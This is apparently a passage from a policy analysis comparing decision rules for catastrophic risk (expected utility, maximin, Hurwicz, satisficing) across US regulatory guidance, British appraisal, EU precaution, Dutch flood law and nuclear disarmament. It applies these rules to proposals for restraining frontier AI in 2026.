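An executive order from 1993 requires American agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews their work for the White House, explains how in guidance called Circular A-4. The original 2003 version and OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) use the same test, a simple form of expected utility with money in place of utility.

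The 2003 version has a short passage on cases where nobody can estimate probabilities. In those cases, agencies may present several plausible scenarios, add any information that helps show which is most likely, and consider more research before they regulate. Farber (2022) complains in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* that officials get no advice on how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results. An agency that followed the passage could work out the result of each policy in each scenario and still have no rule for choosing a policy.

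OMB revised the circular in November 2023 under President Biden. It lowered the discount rate, paid more attention to who gains and who loses, and gave more weight to effects abroad. When the draft came out, LawAI, a legal research institute, asked OMB to include catastrophic and existential risks and to give more guidance on irreversible outcomes.

President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision on 31 January 2025, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB restored the 2003 text the next month, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, by Febrizio, Hay and Xie. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) still described the 2003 version as the current guidance in February 2026, and that version appears to remain in force.

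Trump's order also told agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* points out that this in effect replaces the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. Under that comparison, agencies would count what an AI safety rule cost companies but not the catastrophe it might prevent, however large. The order exempts regulations with a foreign affairs or national security function, so an international agreement on restraint would probably be exempt.

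### Two proposals for catastrophic risks

Farber proposes that agencies use Hurwicz's criterion. He calls maximin a "blunt tool", especially where precaution means giving up large opportunities. In Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), he drafts new wording for the circular that would require agencies to analyse even low-probability catastrophes, provided the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on pure conjecture. He adapted the wording from the rules for environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know.

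Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, favors keeping benefit-cost analysis. Policymakers have to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and Phillips-Robins regards every choice as an implicit bet on the probabilities. He supports this with the Dutch book argument, which shows that someone whose bets break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. He concludes that deep uncertainty is incoherent as an idea in practical policymaking.

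The Dutch book argument gives a government a reason to be consistent, but it does not make the government's probabilities accurate, and critics of AI risk estimates dispute their accuracy. Phillips-Robins is more persuasive when he argues that precaution offers no clear guidance when both acting and not acting could lead to disaster. Research on dangerous pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it, and AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity.

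Phillips-Robins does not trust the numbers alone either. If a calculation depends on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome, he wants the agency to make a plausible case in words as well. One of his reasons is that larger claims can deserve less belief. In a simple version, past policies had benefits spread normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 100, and an analyst estimates the benefit of a new policy at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives an expected benefit of

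X × 100²/(100² + X²).

A claimed benefit of 100 is then worth 50, and a claimed benefit of 5,000 is worth 2. This result depends on the benefits of past policies having thin tails. If those benefits followed the earlier density 1/(2x²), the expected benefit would level off as the claim grew instead of shrinking towards zero. The calculation therefore gives a government that already believes in fat tails no reason to ignore a transformation.

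Neither proposal would settle whether a country should forgo frontier AI, because Circular A-4 covers only formal rulemaking. Phillips-Robins therefore also proposed an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their fields.

### British appraisal and European precaution

British officials appraise policies under the *Green Book*, the Treasury's guide to valuing costs and benefits. When they are unsure of a figure, they can calculate its switching value, the value at which another option would become better. This resembles the breakeven analysis Sunstein recommends, so the *Green Book* approach is consistent with maximizing expected utility while checking the weakest estimates.

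The *Green Book* also allows for catastrophe in an unusual place, its discount rate. Cordes explains that the Treasury's 3.5% rate combines 1.5% for time preference with 2% for expected growth. Of that 1.5%, one percentage point has traditionally been an allowance for events devastating enough to wipe out or radically change a policy's returns. At 1% a year, the chance of such an event within 30 years is about 26%.

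A higher allowance for the risk of catastrophe makes future benefits count for less. That is sensible when appraising a bridge that a war might destroy, but misleading for a policy meant to prevent the catastrophe, because the policy changes the risk. An official appraising AI restraint would need to model that change separately.

The European Union's treaties require environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle, and the courts also apply it to public health. The legal principle is less strict than Gardiner's philosophical version. The European Commission said in 2000 guidance that precautionary measures should be proportionate, consider the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and remain open to review. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic used in animal feed, even though scientists had not proved that it endangered people. The court added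 that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

European officials can act without probabilities, but they still have to consider what they give up by acting. Hurwicz's criterion with a heavy weight on the worst case is probably the closest match to this approach, though that is an interpretation, since EU law prescribes no weight.

### Flood standards and the one percent doctrine

In 1953 a North Sea storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The mathematician David van Dantzig then worked out the best height for the dikes by comparing the cost of building them with the expected flood damage. In 2017 Dutch law added a minimum level of protection, under which nobody living behind the main flood defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood by 2050. Stricter standards apply where a flood could kill many people at once or do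 exceptional economic damage.

This fits satisficing, and more exactly the rule of maximising the average above a floor. The law states the floor, and the government used cost-benefit analysis to decide where to exceed it, so the classification needs little interpretation. The standard depends on probabilities, but engineers can estimate them from long records of storms and water levels.

Few AI programmes would meet the Dutch limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, this is about 5 in 100,000 a year, or five times the limit. The median AI expert's estimate was 3%, which is almost 40 times the limit when spread the same way. A government could still reasonably accept more risk from AI than from the sea, because restraint might mean forgoing the transformation, while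 a higher dike has few drawbacks besides its cost.

American security policy came closer to maximin after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports Vice President Dick Cheney as saying that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, officials had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response".

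Applied to the payoff table, the doctrine would require restraint given a 1% chance of catastrophe, because restraint yields 0 instead of −1,000. But given a 1% chance of a rival's breakout, it would require development, which yields −50 instead of −200. If both dangers pass the threshold, the doctrine requires both restraint and development. Maximin avoids this contradiction by comparing the worst case of each option, and it selects restraint.

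The doctrine's influence on policy is uncertain. At a White House (2003) briefing on the intelligence used to justify the Iraq war, an official recalled that the United States had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, and said policymakers would not risk American lives by trusting "dictators and madmen". This is worst-case reasoning, but the official stated no threshold and was defending a war that had already begun.

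### What Ukraine received for its warheads

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union collapsed, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States promised at least $175 million towards the cost of disarmament.

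In December 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. On the same day, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Ukraine was due the fuel and money whether or not anyone attacked it. The assurances covered an attack, the outcome that matters most under maximin, but they obliged nobody to fight for Ukraine, and Russia, one of the three countries that gave them, was the most likely attacker. A country asked to forgo frontier AI has the same reason to seek a protector other than its main rival.

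Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons is consistent with more than one rule, so we can't infer from the deal which one its government used. It may have been satisficing, since the fuel, money and recognition it accepted met its immediate needs. But a government that maximised expected utility might have accepted the same terms, because Ukraine was poor, could not readily use the weapons, and would have faced isolation if it had kept them.

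### AI policy in 2026

Current AI laws rely heavily on thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

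These laws resemble satisficing, but the computing thresholds only determine which developers have extra duties. A developer that meets those duties may keep building larger models. The EU's voluntary code of practice fits the rule better, because companies that sign it decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and agree not to proceed if a model exceeds that limit. The code's weakness is that each company sets its own limit.

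In November, Amodei proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

On the payoff table's figures, and at a discount rate of 3%, one such wait of 90 days lowers the value of a transformation by only about 36 units. With equal probabilities, the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 24%, provided it does not help a rival to break out. Amodei's plan is closest to robust decision making, since developers would proceed in steps and test for failures along the way, but this is an outsider's reading.

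According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Tests that only the largest developers could afford might protect those companies from competition, even if the tests also made AI safer. Sacks's objection is a reason for the government to set the standard independently of the companies, but it does not show that having no standard would be better.

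On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Taken literally, the British position treats permanent human control as a minimum that no gain could justify giving up, which would make it a form of satisficing. But officials could apply such a minimum only if they could tell whether humans were still in control. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so a precise standard may not come soon. Unlike the draft treaty to postpone superintelligence, neither his proposal nor Amodei's would require a country to forgo frontier AI.

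### Whether a published rule binds a government

Farber favours Hurwicz's criterion partly because legislators and journalists can challenge each judgement officials make in applying it. Phillips-Robins similarly argues that having to give reasons improves decisions and makes them more legitimate. A published rule also lets a payer work out how much compensation would be enough.

A country may gain from committing itself too. If its law forbids ministers to accept less than a set amount, they can hold out for that amount without bluffing, though they still risk losing a deal that would have benefited both sides.

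Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that officials follow it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* reports substantial noncompliance with Circular A-4, which neither version of the circular would be likely to fix.

Governments can also change a rule to get the decisions they want. Viscusi observes in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that the Biden administration's revision of Circular A-4 made it easier for regulations to pass a benefit-cost test, and thinks any Republican administration would probably have revoked it. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports the objection that the Trump administration restored the old version without the peer review the law requires.

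The discount rate alone can make a large difference. Suppose that restraint prevents the catastrophe but delays the transformation by ten years, and that the four states are equally likely. At a discount rate of r, the delayed transformation is worth 5,000/(1 + r)^10 today.

| Guidance | Discount rate | Value today of the delayed transformation | Sufficient compensation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Circular A-4, 2003 (higher rate) | 7% | 2,542 | 407 |
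| *Green Book* | 3.5% | 3,545 | 156 |
| Circular A-4, 2003 (lower rate) | 3% | 3,720 | 112 |
| Circular A-4, 2023 | 2% | 4,102 | 17 |

An administration could justify developing AI by using the 7% rate, which makes restraint look expensive, or justify restraint by using 2%, which makes its cost look close to zero. Officials can also leave out a harm. The Trump administration told agencies to omit climate damage from their analyses unless the law requires it, according to Environmental Health News' *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. The equivalent for AI would be to leave catastrophes out of the analysis.

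Still, Viscusi notes that Republican and Democratic administrations both used the 2003 version for 21 years. People who write a rule before they know which party will apply it, or to what, have less opportunity to bias it. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro (2025) says that all earlier presidents felt bound by the norm that benefit-cost analysis leads to better regulation. He fears that recent instructions to ignore it in some cases may end that restraint, because a later president who favours regulation will have little reason to demand analysis that the other party skipped.

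A commitment to forgo AI would be harder to keep than a rule about appraisal, because the temptation to abandon it could suddenly grow. Suppose a government uses maximin and forgoes AI without being paid to. Some years later a transformation begins abroad, and its citizens can see the 5,000 they are missing. A new government could then switch rules and restart development without losing any payment.

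A payer who wants the agreement to last should therefore offer more than the present government's rule requires. Promising 4,200 in the event of a transformation doesn't make the agreement more attractive under maximin, but it would be enough to keep a later government in the agreement if that government switched to equal probabilities, minimax regret or Hurwicz's criterion with equal weights. The payment would also come due when that government was most tempted to leave.
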